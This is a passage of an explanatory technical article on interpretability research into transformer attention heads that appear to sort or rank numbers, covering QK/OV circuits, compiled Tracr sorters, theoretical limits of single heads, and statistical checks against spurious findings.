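# Attention heads that sort or rank token values: the evidence, its ambiguity, and how to test a claimed function

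## What an attention head does and what sorting would ask of it

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It moves information between positions in a text. At each position, the head assigns weights to the positions available to it and returns a weighted average of vectors read from them. A transformer contains many heads. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use as a test case, has 144. Some heads appear to order information. For example, one head may attend to the largest number in a list, and another to the next number up from the current one or to the item that ranks third. People describe such heads as sorting or ranking.

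Researchers assign functions to heads to explain a model's behaviour by its parts, and so predict what the model will do on untested inputs. A wrong label leads to wrong predictions, and anyone who relies on it to edit or remove heads will change something other than what they intended. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) rechecked a head in the small language model Pythia-160M that earlier work had labelled a "previous-token" head. They found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of 150 texts.

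### The parts of a transformer

A transformer works on tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words, punctuation marks and numbers. Researchers who train small transformers to sort lists usually give every number its own token, but a large language model may split a long number into several tokens. The model converts each token into a vector, called its embedding, using a lookup matrix $W_E$.

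Each position in the text carries a vector called the residual stream, which is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each later component reads from that sum and adds its own result to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself.

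In each layer, several attention heads first run in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle, then transforms the vector at each position separately. Only the heads move information between positions, so an MLP can compare two numbers only after some head has brought information about both to the same position.

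After the last layer, the unembedding matrix $W_U$ converts the residual stream into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the token with the highest logit is the model's most likely output.

Attention alone ignores the order of its input tokens. Shuffling the input shuffles the outputs in the same way, a property that the textbook *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) calls permutation equivariance. Models therefore need a positional encoding, which is extra information about where each token stands. This information matters much more for writing a sorted list, where the smallest number has to go in a particular place, than for finding the largest number, which is the same in any order.

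GPT-style language models also apply a causal mask, which lets each position attend only to itself and earlier positions. The mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, so their weights become zero. The older BERT-style models have no such mask, so every position can attend to the whole input.

Recent models still use this structure. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, finds them surprisingly similar to GPT-2. Most have replaced the original positional encodings with rotary ones, which build position into the comparison between two tokens. Many also use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share key and value vectors (both defined below). Neither change affects a head's basic steps.

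### One head, step by step

We write $x_i$ for the residual stream at position $i$. We omit layer normalisation, a rescaling step before each read, as Elhage and colleagues mostly do. An attention head has four learned matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ and $W_O$, and computes its output at position $i$ as follows.

1. It multiplies the residual stream at position $i$ by $W_Q$ to get a query, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
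2. It multiplies the residual stream at every available position $j$ by $W_K$ to get a key, $k_j = W_K x_j$, and by $W_V$ to get a value vector, $v_j = W_V x_j$.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension $d$. The result is the attention score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$.
4. It passes the scores through softmax, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. This gives the attention weights, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_m e^{s_{im}}$.
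5. It averages the value vectors with those weights, $r_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$.
6. It multiplies the average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

The division in step 3 keeps the scores from growing with the dimension of the vectors. Very large scores would make the softmax gradients nearly vanish, and training would stall.

The score between two positions depends only on those positions, but the weight depends on every score in the row, because softmax makes the weights sum to one. A number can therefore lose most of its weight when a larger number joins the list, even if its own score stays the same. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that positions compete in an attention pattern, so explaining why a head attended to one token may also require explaining why it did not attend to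 the others.

### The QK and OV circuits

Elhage and colleagues distinguish two computations in the steps above. One determines where the head attends, and the other determines how that attention affects the output.

Substituting the definitions of query and key into the score gives, apart from the scaling factor,

$$s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j .$$

The matrices $W_Q^\top$ and $W_K$ always act together, so one can multiply them into a single matrix, $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$. Similarly, the head's output is $\sum_j a_{ij} W_O W_V x_j$, so one can define $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$.

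In the first layer the residual stream is still just the embedding, plus any positional information. Adding the embedding and unembedding to the two products therefore turns them into tables over tokens:

- the QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, has a row for every query token and a column for every token the head might attend to, and each entry is the (unscaled) score for that pair;
- the OV circuit, $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, has a column for every attended token and a row for every possible output token, and each entry is the change in that output's logit if the head puts all its weight on the attended token.

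Each table has 2.5 billion entries for a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, but only 10,000 for a toy model whose vocabulary is the numbers 0 to 99. The smaller table fits in a single picture, which is a large part of why toy models are appealing for this question.

The two circuits are independent in that, once the attention weights are fixed, the head's effect on the logits is a linear function of the attended tokens, however those weights were computed. In many of the heads that Elhage and colleagues examined, the OV circuit copies, meaning that attending to a token raises that token's logit. By their measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model were mostly copying. But the architecture doesn't require this. A head could attend to the largest number on every list and lower that number's logit. Judged by its QK circuit alone, such a head would look like one that finds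 the maximum and outputs it.

Both tables also leave out more in deeper layers. From the second layer on, the residual stream holds the outputs of earlier heads (and MLPs, where the model has them) along with the embedding, and the head's queries, keys and values can all draw on those outputs. The plain token-by-token product therefore captures only part of what determines the scores. Elhage and colleagues found heads in two-layer models whose attention could be explained only by taking into account a particular head in the layer below.

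### Token value and value vector

The word "value" has two unrelated meanings here. The *token value* is the number, or the place in an ordering, that a token stands for, so the token "12" has token value 12. The *value vector* is the $v_j$ of step 2, typically a list of 64 or 128 numbers, which the head reads from a position and averages into its output. Every token has a value vector, including "the" and the comma.

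A model has to infer the order of token values from its training examples, because its embeddings start out random. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) trained networks to locate the smallest or largest integer in a sequence, and they note in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that random embeddings provide no ordering information. Before training, the embedding of "12" is no more likely to be close to that of "13" than to that of "2".

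If a head uses token values, they can appear in its keys, its value vectors, or both. A head whose keys encode a number's size can attend by size. It may not pass the size on, though, since its value vectors might instead carry the position of the attended token, which a later layer could use to fetch the number.

### A worked example

Suppose a list contains the tokens 3, 7 and 12, and a head gives each one a score of 0.5 times its token value, whatever the query token is. Suppose also that the value vectors pass the number on unchanged, as a single coordinate. At a position with access to all three tokens, the head computes this:

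| Token | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Weight × number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 33.1 | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 6.0 | 403.4 | 0.91 | 10.98 |

The last column adds up to about 11.5. That is not a sorted list, and it is not quite the maximum either.

The average could not have been exactly 12, the maximum, because softmax gives every available token some positive weight, so the 3 and the 7 always lower the average a little. In geometric terms, as Richter and Wattenhofer point out, the average always lies inside the region that the value vectors enclose (their convex hull), which here is the interval from 3 to 12. Larger gaps between the scores would bring the average closer to 12.

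The number of items also matters. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) trained a small network with a single head to report a feature of the largest item in sets of up to 16 items. The head attended cleanly to the largest item at those sizes, but on larger sets its attention spread out, eventually approaching equal weight on every item.

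With the same attention weights, a model can still output exactly 12 if its OV circuit represents the numbers differently. If the circuit gives each number its own direction and copies it, the head adds about 0.01 to the logit for "3", 0.08 to the logit for "7" and 0.91 to the logit for "12" (times some constant). The model then answers "12" unless another component outweighs the head.

With a causal mask, and using the single coordinate again, the head produces an output at each position. On the list 12, 3, 7 it returns 12, 11.9 and 11.5, which is roughly a running maximum. On the list 3, 7, 12 it returns 3, 6.5 and 11.5, which looks rather like a sorted list, but only because the input was already in order.

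### From one average to a sorted list

A head therefore returns one weighted average at each query position. A sorted list of three numbers needs three different results, which must come from several query positions with different queries, from a later layer that works on what an earlier one has gathered, or from several output steps in a row.

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) gives one way to sort in RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer without a causal mask. The program needs two layers with one head each. An example input is the list 7, 12, 3, with a marker token in front.

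The first head works out how many numbers are smaller than each one. From the position of the 12, it attends equally to the marker, the 7 and the 3. What it reads is a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else, so the average is 1/3. The MLP inverts this to get 3, subtracts one for the marker, and has the answer: two numbers are smaller than 12. For the 7 the average is 1/2 and the count is one; for the 3 the head attends to the marker alone and the count is zero. (Where two numbers are equal, the program counts the earlier one as smaller.)

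The second head moves the numbers. The query at the first output position matches the number with a count of zero, the next query matches the number with a count of one, and so on, which produces 3, 7, 12. The first head counts by averaging and the second looks up a position that the first has determined, so neither head sorts by itself.

A GPT-style model has to sort differently because its early positions have no access to the rest of the list. It can read the whole list and then write the sorted version one token at a time, using each new token as the next query. Some head has to pick out 3 when the query is the separator after the list, 7 when the query is 3, and 12 when the query is 7. A head that attends from the current number to the smallest number above it would work for the second and third steps. It still selects only one number at a time, so the sorted order comes from running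 it repeatedly.

A transformer can sort without any head that selects by size. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers to sort sequences of up to 100 tokens from an alphabet of 100. Models with the two layers that their program calls for averaged 99.8% accuracy, while one-layer models reached 99.0% with one head and 99.9% with two. Attention in the one-layer models was fairly uniform. Weiss and colleagues infer that these models used the small alphabet to do a bucket sort. A head that attends to every token can measure how often each one occurs, and the model can then compute locally, at each output position, which token belongs there.

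Saying that a head "sorts" is at best shorthand. At each query position, a single head can select one number or a blend of several, based on size or position, and the rest of the model turns those selections into a list.

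## Stating exactly what the head is claimed to do

The labels "sorting head" and "ranking head" fit at least six different functions. These functions differ in where the head attends (its QK circuit), how the attended token affects the output (its OV circuit), or both. Testing a claim about a head requires knowing which function the claimant means.

### Six candidate functions

The table gives each function in its pure form. The predictions refer to the list 3, 7, 12.

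| Function | QK pattern | OV effect | Prediction that sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the largest (or smallest) number | Score rises (or falls) with token value, whatever the query token | Usually copies the attended number | Changing the query token from 7 to 3 leaves attention on the 12 |
| Attend to the next larger number | Score is highest for the smallest number above the query token | Copies the attended number | Changing the query token from 7 to 3 moves attention from the 12 to the 7 |
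| Attend to all smaller numbers | Equal scores for every number below the query token, far lower scores for the rest | Writes a quantity that depends on how many there are, which a later step turns into a rank | With 12 as the query token, replacing the 3 by a 5 leaves the head's output unchanged |
| Attend to the nth item | Score depends on the item's place in the list | Copies the item | Swapping the 3 and the 12 leaves attention on the same place, so the head copies a different number |
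| Attend evenly | Roughly equal scores for every number | Adds some evidence for each number present, and leaves the ordering to the OV circuit and later steps | Attention stays flat on every list |
| Turn a token into its successor | Any pattern that puts the weight on one number | Raises the logit of the number that follows: attending to 7 raises "8" | The head raises "8" although the list contains no 8 |

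When the query token is 7, a head that attends to the largest number, a head that attends to the next larger number, and a head that attends to the third item all attend to the 12. A single attention pattern can therefore fit three of the six claims.

"The nth item" is also ambiguous. It can mean the item at position n in the input or the nth smallest number. Weiss and colleagues give a RASP example of the first meaning, which selects the item at index 1, counting from zero, and copies it to every position, so "hey" becomes "eee". A head cannot find the nth smallest number from the tokens alone. Suppose a head uses the same query each time and attends to the second smallest number. It must score 7 above 12 on the list 3, 7, 12, but 12 above 7 on the list 7, 12, 15. Since a score depends only on the two positions involved, no fixed set of scores works for both lists, and some earlier component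 has to work out the ranks first.

Two heads can also share a QK pattern and serve different purposes. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) describes agents that learned to sort a list by swapping its items. Their attention weights rise with the number, much like those of a largest-number head, but the rest of the network computes the differences between consecutive weights and makes the swap where the difference is largest. It therefore uses the whole graded set of weights, and which number is largest matters little.

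### The sort program as a compiled transformer

The two-layer RASP program only describes the steps for sorting: it counts, for each number, how many others are smaller and then uses that count to place it. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built *Tracr*, a compiler that converts such programs into the weights of a working transformer. The resulting model needs no training, and its heads do exactly what the program specifies.

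For a list without repeated numbers, Tracr produces two layers with one working head each. The head in layer one can be called the counting head and the head in layer two the placing head. Neither has a causal mask. Take the list 7, 12, 3, 9, with a marker token in front and places numbered from 0. The first layer computes the following:

| Number | 7 | 12 | 3 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting head attends equally to | marker, 3 | marker, 7, 3, 9 | marker | marker, 7, 3 |
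| Counting head writes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/3 |
| MLP writes (the rank) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

With $w$ smaller numbers, the head writes $x = 1/(1+w)$, and the MLP recovers the rank as $w = 1/x - 1$.

The placing head then matches places with ranks. Place 0 attends to the number with rank 0, which is the 3. Place 1 attends to the 7, place 2 to the 9 and place 3 to the 12. The head copies each number, so the output is 3, 7, 9, 12. The MLP in the second layer does nothing.

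Softmax gives every token some weight, so Tracr approximates this selection with large differences in score. By default, a selected pair scores 100 and any other pair scores 0, so an unselected token gets $e^{100}$ times less weight than a selected one. In the counting head, the marker also scores 100, so it always gets as much weight as a selected token. If a head should attend to the marker only when nothing else matches, the marker can score 50 instead.

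Small differences in wording change the function. The listing that Lindner and colleagues print has "≤" where the code that DeepMind (2022) released has "<". With "≤", each number's count includes itself, so the ranks run from 1 to 4, place 0 stays empty, and no place matches the 12's rank of 4.

### Duplicates

The program as it stands fails on repeated numbers. On the list 7, 3, 7, 9, both 7s have one smaller number and so get rank 1, while the 9 gets rank 3. Place 1 attends to both 7s, and place 2, where the second 7 should be, has no match and is left empty.

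Weiss and colleagues break ties by position, which requires a head that attends to every number that is either smaller, or equal and earlier. Tracr does not support this because, as Lindner and colleagues explain, a single head has no general way to attend equally to every token that meets at least one of two conditions. If the scores for the two conditions are added, a token that meets both gets 200 and a token that meets only one gets 100, so softmax puts nearly all the weight on tokens that meet both.

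Their alternative uses an extra MLP to remove the ties before any head compares the numbers. The MLP adds a small fraction of each number's position to that number. With a maximum length of 4, the list 7, 3, 7, 9 becomes 7, 3.25, 7.5, 9.75. The ranks are now 1, 0, 2 and 3, and the output is 3, 7, 7, 9. The fractions must stay below the smallest difference between distinct numbers, or the adjustment would change the order. The counting head still attends to smaller numbers, but it compares the adjusted numbers instead of the original inputs.

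### Using the compiled model as a positive control

A positive control is a case where the experimenter already knows the answer a sound test should give. The compiled sorter can serve as one for any method that assigns functions to heads, because the program determines each head's function.

The placing head is a good control because it is easy to mistake for a head that attends by size. Its keys carry ranks, its queries carry places, and the numbers themselves pass only through the OV circuit. On every four-number list, the last place attends to the largest number, so an investigator who examined only that place would call it a largest-number head. On a five-number list, the fourth place attends to the second largest number. Overwriting the stored ranks would redirect the head even if every number stayed the same, so a method that reports "attends by size" has failed the control.

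Passing a test on compiled models is weaker evidence about a method than failing one. Lindner and colleagues call such tests a minimum bar because compiled models are simpler than trained ones. For instance, Tracr stores every variable in its own set of dimensions, and a method could succeed by relying on that separation.

Lindner and colleagues also tried to make the sorter more realistic by compressing it into fewer dimensions. They froze the compiled weights and trained only a projection of the residual stream, penalizing differences from each layer's original output. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones stayed near 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction. It appeared to store each rank as a single number, whereas the compiled model uses a separate dimension for every possible rank. The program's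 annotations therefore no longer described the model exactly.

Trained models can depart further from the program. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size their program calls for. The best one reached 99.96% accuracy on sorting, but its attention did not match the program's. They then trained another with an added penalty for attention patterns that differed from the program's. That model reached 99.0% accuracy on an alphabet of 52 tokens, with attention similar to the program's. So a transformer can learn this method of sorting, but high accuracy alone is poor evidence that it has.

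### What one head cannot do

*Transformer Heads Looking for Order* (Van Doornmalen, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, September 2026) proves that no one-layer transformer with one head can check whether bit strings of every length are ordered, while a one-layer transformer with two heads can. A string is ordered if no 1 comes before a 0, so 00111 is ordered and 01011 is not.

Their transformers have an MLP after the attention step, and the network's size and weights stay the same at all lengths. Covering every length matters because a large enough MLP could memorise the answers for any single length.

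The two-head construction is short. Each position $i$ supplies its number $i$, the square $i^2$ and its bit $x_i$. The model gives its answer at the last position, $n$, so the query there contains $n$ and $n^2$. The two heads use opposite scores:

$$s^{(1)}_i = in - x_i n^2, \qquad s^{(2)}_i = x_i n^2 - in .$$

In head 1, the term $-x_i n^2$ gives every 1 a lower attention score than every 0, and the term $in$ gives later positions higher scores, so the head attends to the last 0. Head 2 attends to the first 1. Each head returns the position it attends to, and the MLP checks whether the first 1 comes directly after the last 0.

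For 00111, the scores in head 1 are 5, 10, −10, −5 and 0, with the highest at position 2. Head 2 has the same scores with the signs reversed, and its highest is at position 3. Since 3 comes directly after 2, the string is ordered. For 01011, head 1 attends to position 3 and head 2 to position 2, so the check fails. The top score always leads by at least $n$, which keeps the averages close enough to whole positions for the MLP to compare them. (A string of identical bits has no last 0 or no first 1. To cover this case, the heads also return the bits they attend to.)

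The impossibility proof for one head relies on softmax having a single denominator. If the last bit of the string is fixed, each term in the head's weighted average depends on one bit, its position and $n$, so the numerator and the denominator are both linear functions of the bits. The MLP and the final choice of output amount to a fixed number $C$ of linear comparisons. Every coordinate of the head's output has the same positive denominator, so multiplying through by it leaves $C$ linear inequalities in the bits. Geometrically, the bit strings are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and the model can separate them only with $C$ flat cuts, however long the strings become.

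No fixed number of cuts is enough. For example, the strings 00101 and 01011 are both unordered, and the midpoint between them is (0, ½, ½, ½, 1), which is also the midpoint between the ordered strings 00001 and 01111. A cut with both unordered strings on one side would also have the midpoint on that side, so at least one of the two ordered strings would be there too. The two unordered strings therefore need different cuts to separate them from the ordered strings.

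Van Doornmalen and colleagues find ever larger families of strings that conflict in this way. They use Ramsey's theorem, a result about patterns that every sufficiently large structure must contain, to show that the number of cuts needed grows without limit. Because the model may combine its $C$ comparisons in any way, they apply the argument to a group of ordered strings that all give the same results on those comparisons. Some such group contains at least $(n+1)/2^C$ of the $n+1$ ordered strings. The argument fails with two heads, because clearing two different denominators produces products of bits, so the inequalities are no longer linear.

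The theorem is about checking whether a list is in order, which is a different task from sorting it. In the same idealised setting, one head that attends evenly can sort a bit string, using a bucket sort like the one Weiss and colleagues inferred. Checking depends on the original arrangement, which sorting discards. The theorem therefore rules out the claim that one head in a one-layer model detects whether lists of any length are in order, but leaves open whether one head can sort them.

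### Sorting by repeated correction

A transformer can also sort by improving a rough answer from layer to layer. Daneshmand (2026), in *In-Context Learning for Discrete Optimal Transport*, proves that a transformer with fixed weights can approximately sort lists of any length this way.

The proof treats sorting as an optimal transport problem, which here means matching the numbers in the list to the places 1, 2, 3 and so on with the smallest total squared distance. For the numbers 7 and 12, the total is $(7-1)^2 + (12-2)^2 = 136$ for the sorted matching and $(7-2)^2 + (12-1)^2 = 146$ for the reversed one. The matching with the smallest total always puts the numbers in order.

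Attention produces soft weights, so the construction looks for a soft matching: a table with a row for each number and a column for each place, in which all rows and columns have the same total. A penalty of strength $\lambda$ discourages sharp tables. The best table then has entries of the form

$$P_{ij} = \exp\!\left(\frac{-(x_i - y_j)^2 + u_i + v_j}{\lambda} - 1\right),$$

where $x_i$ is a number, $y_j$ is a place, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ are adjustments that make the totals come out right. Apart from normalisation, this is the form of softmax attention. What remains is to find the adjustments, and the model does this by gradient descent, a method that repeatedly takes small steps towards a better solution.

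Daneshmand's *Provable optimal transport with transformers* (2024), an earlier version of the work, gives the construction in detail. Every layer has two heads. One measures how far each row's total is from its target and corrects $u$, and the other does the same for the columns and $v$. Together they perform one step per layer. The input needs extra columns as working memory for the adjustments.

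At layer 2,000, the attention weights turned the list 0.5, 0.75, 0.25, 0.0 into 0.018, 0.24, 0.50, 0.73, close to the correct 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75. The same weights also approximately sorted a list of eight numbers. Daneshmand's error bound for the 2026 version shrinks with the square root of the number of layers, so halving it takes four times as many layers. Training can find a much shallower solution. A 20-layer model trained on lists of seven numbers had attention patterns that approached the correct matching layer by layer, and it also did well on lists of eight and nine.

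No single head does the sorting in these constructions. A late head's attention pattern may match the sorted order almost exactly, but the match depends on adjustments that earlier layers computed. Saying that this head sorts would leave out most of the algorithm.

### The parts of a complete claim

A complete claim states what both circuits do, for example "attends to the largest number and raises its logit". It must also specify four other things.

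A precise claim about what a head does specifies the range of inputs it covers, including list length, the size of the numbers and the gaps between neighbouring numbers in sorted order. Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 distinct integers. In some of these models, only the first attention layer mattered. Those models sorted random lists without error but failed on lists of consecutive integers, even short ones. Such lists are so rare among random samples that the measured accuracy did not reveal the failure.

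Long sequences are a particular problem for heads that count, so a claim that holds for ten numbers may well fail for a thousand. A head that writes $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is the count, separates counts of 1 and 2 by 0.17, but counts of 50 and 51 by only 0.0004. According to *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), a transformer that implements this kind of count needs weights that grow linearly with the length of the sequence.

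The claim should also specify how attention depends on the query. A largest-number head attends the same way for every query token, but a next-larger head's attention depends on the current number, and the attention of Tracr's placing head depends on the current place. The claim should cover special cases too. In the task that Gatmiry and colleagues set, the model has to output the smallest number when the query is the separator after the list. "Attends to the next larger number" does not cover that step, because the separator has no size. It also does not cover the case where the query is the largest number, because no number in the list is larger.

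Duplicate values affect the candidate functions differently. A next-larger head skips the second 7 in the list 3, 7, 7, 9 because it is not larger than the first. Gatmiry and colleagues point out that a single attention layer without positional information cannot sort lists with duplicates, because the model must track how many copies to output.

A head that finds an extreme value can fail when the runner-up is repeated. Suppose the correct number has score $a_1$ and each of $n$ copies of the runner-up has score $a_2$. The correct number gets more weight than all the copies together only if $e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}$, or equivalently $a_1 - a_2 > \log n$. Gatmiry and colleagues derive this condition for finding the minimum, and it also holds for the maximum. If a head's scores are 0.5 times the token value, a 12 leads an 11 by 0.5, which is less than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, so two 11s together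 outweigh the 12. Copies of the 12 do no harm, because they share the weight and contribute the same number.

Finally, the claim must specify the head's causal role. A head is necessary if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when no other head contributes. It is a contributor if it pushes the output towards the right answer but other components could produce that answer without it.

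A head's role can vary across models and inputs. Gatmiry and colleagues trained several models with the same architecture on the same data. Removing the second attention layer left accuracy intact in some of them and reduced it to about zero in others. Most of the models that failed could still pick the next number correctly when it was exactly one higher than the current one, so in those models the second head is necessary only for larger gaps.

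A complete claim about Tracr's counting head would cover lists of distinct numbers within the vocabulary and length for which Tracr compiled the model. On these lists, the head attends from each number equally to the marker and to all smaller numbers, and it writes $1/(1+w)$, where $w$ is how many smaller numbers there are. The claim excludes lists with repeated numbers because equal numbers would get equal ranks. The head is necessary for the sorted output but not sufficient, because the placing head has to move the numbers.

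## What attention patterns and rank correlations can show

Most tests of a claimed sorting head begin with a plot of its attention, a grid with a row for each query position and a column for each position the head can attend to. Darker cells mark larger weights. For a largest-number head, the darkest cell in every row should be in the column of the largest number. Each plot covers only one list, so researchers use summary measures to compare attention with the numbers across many lists.

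### Three ways to score a pattern

Suppose a head can attend to the numbers 3, 7, 9 and 12. The share of pairs in order is the fraction of the six pairs in which the larger number gets the larger weight. Rank correlation measures how closely two orderings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical). Kendall's version is twice the share of pairs in order, minus one. Spearman's version is the ordinary correlation between the ranks of the numbers and the ranks of the weights. The top-token share is the fraction of lists on which the head gives its largest weight to the token the claim predicts.

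The table applies these measures to three invented heads.

| Head | Weights on 3, 7, 9, 12 | Pairs in order | Kendall | Spearman | Largest weight on 12? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02, 0.10, 0.08, 0.80 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 | yes |
| B | 0.02, 0.10, 0.45, 0.43 | 83% | 0.67 | 0.80 | no |
| C | 0.240, 0.248, 0.252, 0.260 | 100% | 1 | 1 | yes |

Heads A and B have the same rank correlations, although only A attends mostly to the largest number. Head C has perfect scores on every measure but attends almost evenly. None of the measures depends on how large the differences between weights are, so the average weight on the predicted token is worth reporting as well.

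The top-token share also ignores every token except the one with the highest attention weight. In the sorting models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained, the first attention layer typically gives two or three candidate tokens a weight above 0.04, and a later layer may still use the candidates that this measure leaves out.

The right measure also depends on the claimed function. When the query is 3, a next-larger head should put most of its weight on the 7 and little on the 9 and the 12. Its rank correlation with size would be poor even if it worked perfectly, so the top-token share is the better test.

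### Agents that sort by swapping

Bhalla, Fan and colleagues relied on the share of correctly ordered pairs in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (October 2025), the study of agents that sort a list by swapping neighbours. They trained 475 agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of correct examples. Each list held the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 in random order. An agent earned a reward of 1 for the swap that finished sorting the list and lost 0.001 for any other swap.

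The agents were very small transformers, with a single attention head followed by a linear layer. Because of the causal mask, only the last position had access to the whole list, so only the last row of attention scores could reflect the order of all the numbers. Bhalla and colleagues measured how well that row ordered the numbers. They also checked whether the agent chose the swap where the difference between neighbouring entries in that row was largest.

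| | Length 6 | Baseline | Length 8 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in order in the last row | 87% | 50% | 78% | 50% |
| Chosen swap has the largest difference | 76.2% | 45% | 76.8% | 31% |
| Chosen swap has one of the two largest differences | 94.0% | 82% | 92.5% | 61% |

The figures for pairs in order are averages that leveled off once the embeddings had about 30 dimensions. At length 6, 87% means about 2 of the 15 pairs were out of order, and at length 8, 78% means about 6 of 28. The length-8 results leave out the many agents that never learned to sort accurately.

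The paper doesn't give baselines for the swaps, but they matter for interpreting its results. Any swap that corrects two out-of-order neighbours brings the list closer to being sorted, and a list often has several such swaps. If there are $k$, an agent that picks one at random has at most a $1/k$ chance of picking the one with the largest difference. Averaged over all unsorted lists of six, this upper limit is 45%. The chance of picking one of the top two averages at most 82%, so the 94% is less impressive than it looks, and the 76% is stronger evidence for the proposed rule.

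The comparison with unsuccessful agents also supports a link between ordered scores and sorting. The inaccurate length-8 agents ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, close to the 50% expected from a random order. The successful agents had the same architecture and training method, so the order in their scores probably came from learning the task.

Other parts of the behaviour remain unexplained. Length-6 agents with the longest training reached nearly full accuracy with embeddings of about 6 dimensions, but their scores kept getting more orderly up to about 30 dimensions, so agents with less orderly scores could already sort. Even among accurate agents, about a quarter of swaps were not at the largest difference, so something else must have determined those choices. The two findings also overlap, because if the scores are in perfect order, the largest difference always marks a correct swap.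 Across agents, one measure accounted for 56% of the variance in the other.

The "largest difference" may depend on whether it is measured before or after softmax, and the paper is inconsistent about this. Its formula for "attention weights" gives attention scores, the query-key products before softmax, but the text also describes them as values between 0 and 1, as they would be after softmax. Softmax preserves order, so the share of pairs in order is the same either way, but the largest difference may fall between a different pair. For example, scores of 0, 3 and 5 differ most between the first two, while the resulting weights of 0.01, 0.12 and 0.88 differ most between the last two.

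Bhalla and colleagues report no intervention on the scores in the main text or appendix. Removing the head would reveal little, since an agent with one head has no other way to combine information from different numbers. A better test would exchange two scores and check whether the agent makes the swap that the rule now predicts. Without such a test, the results support the claim that accurate agents tend to have ordered scores, but not the claim that they use this order to choose swaps.

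### How often chance produces a perfect order

A head whose attention is unrelated to the size of the numbers can still rank a list perfectly by chance. Attention can rank six distinct numbers in $6! = 720$ possible orders. If all are equally likely and the investigator counts both ascending and descending order as perfect, the probability of a perfect ranking for one list is $2/720$, or 1 in 360.

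A search over 1,000 such heads would therefore yield $1000/360 \approx 2.8$ perfect hits on average. If the heads are independent, the probability of at least one is 94%. Shorter lists produce many more hits. With four numbers, the probability for each head is 1 in 12, which gives an average of 83 hits. A looser criterion also produces more. In 40 of the 720 orders, at most 2 of the 15 pairs are out of place relative to ascending or descending order, so about 56 of the 1,000 heads would match the agents' 87% on a single list.

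Testing the hits on held-out lists removes most of the false ones. If the second list is an independent trial, a false hit has only a 1 in 360 chance of passing, so the expected number of false hits falls from 2.8 to 0.008.

Shuffling the same six numbers does not create an independent trial, however. If a head's attention happens to rank those six tokens in numerical order, it will do so in any arrangement. Held-out lists therefore need new numbers as well as new arrangements. The swapping agents only handled the same six or eight tokens, so even a test on all 720 arrangements of six tokens could not rule out coincidence in one agent. Coincidence is still an unlikely explanation there, because the pattern held on average across many separately trained agents.

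Untrained models provide a second check. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people while scanning its brain. A standard analysis found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's remedy for neural networks is to repeat the whole analysis on copies of the network with random weights. If $B$ random copies give the results $T_1, \dots, T_B$ and the trained model gives $T_{\text{obs}}$, the p-value is

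$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B + 1}.$$

In a search for sorting heads, $T$ should be the score of the best head in each model, so that the maximum is taken over the same number of heads in the trained model and in every random copy. Suppose the best trained head orders 95% of pairs correctly on held-out lists, and the best head does at least as well in 3 of 100 random copies. The p-value is then $4/101$, or about 0.04. With 20 copies, it could not fall below $1/21$, or about 0.048.

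This comparison can overturn a seemingly strong result. In one of the paper's experiments, linear classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations far better than chance at every layer. However, they did not significantly outperform the same classifiers on randomly initialised copies of BERT at any layer.

### Why a readable order may go unused

Even an ordering that passes these checks may not affect the model's answer. The order can arise in the embeddings, and heads can reflect it without doing anything useful with it.

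Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, trained one-layer transformers to compare items from a hidden order of 10, 15 or 20. Singh trained them only on pairs of neighbouring items and tested them on all the other pairs. Singh then computed the principal components of the embeddings, which are the directions along which they vary most. With 15 items, position along the first component had a correlation of 0.96 with rank.

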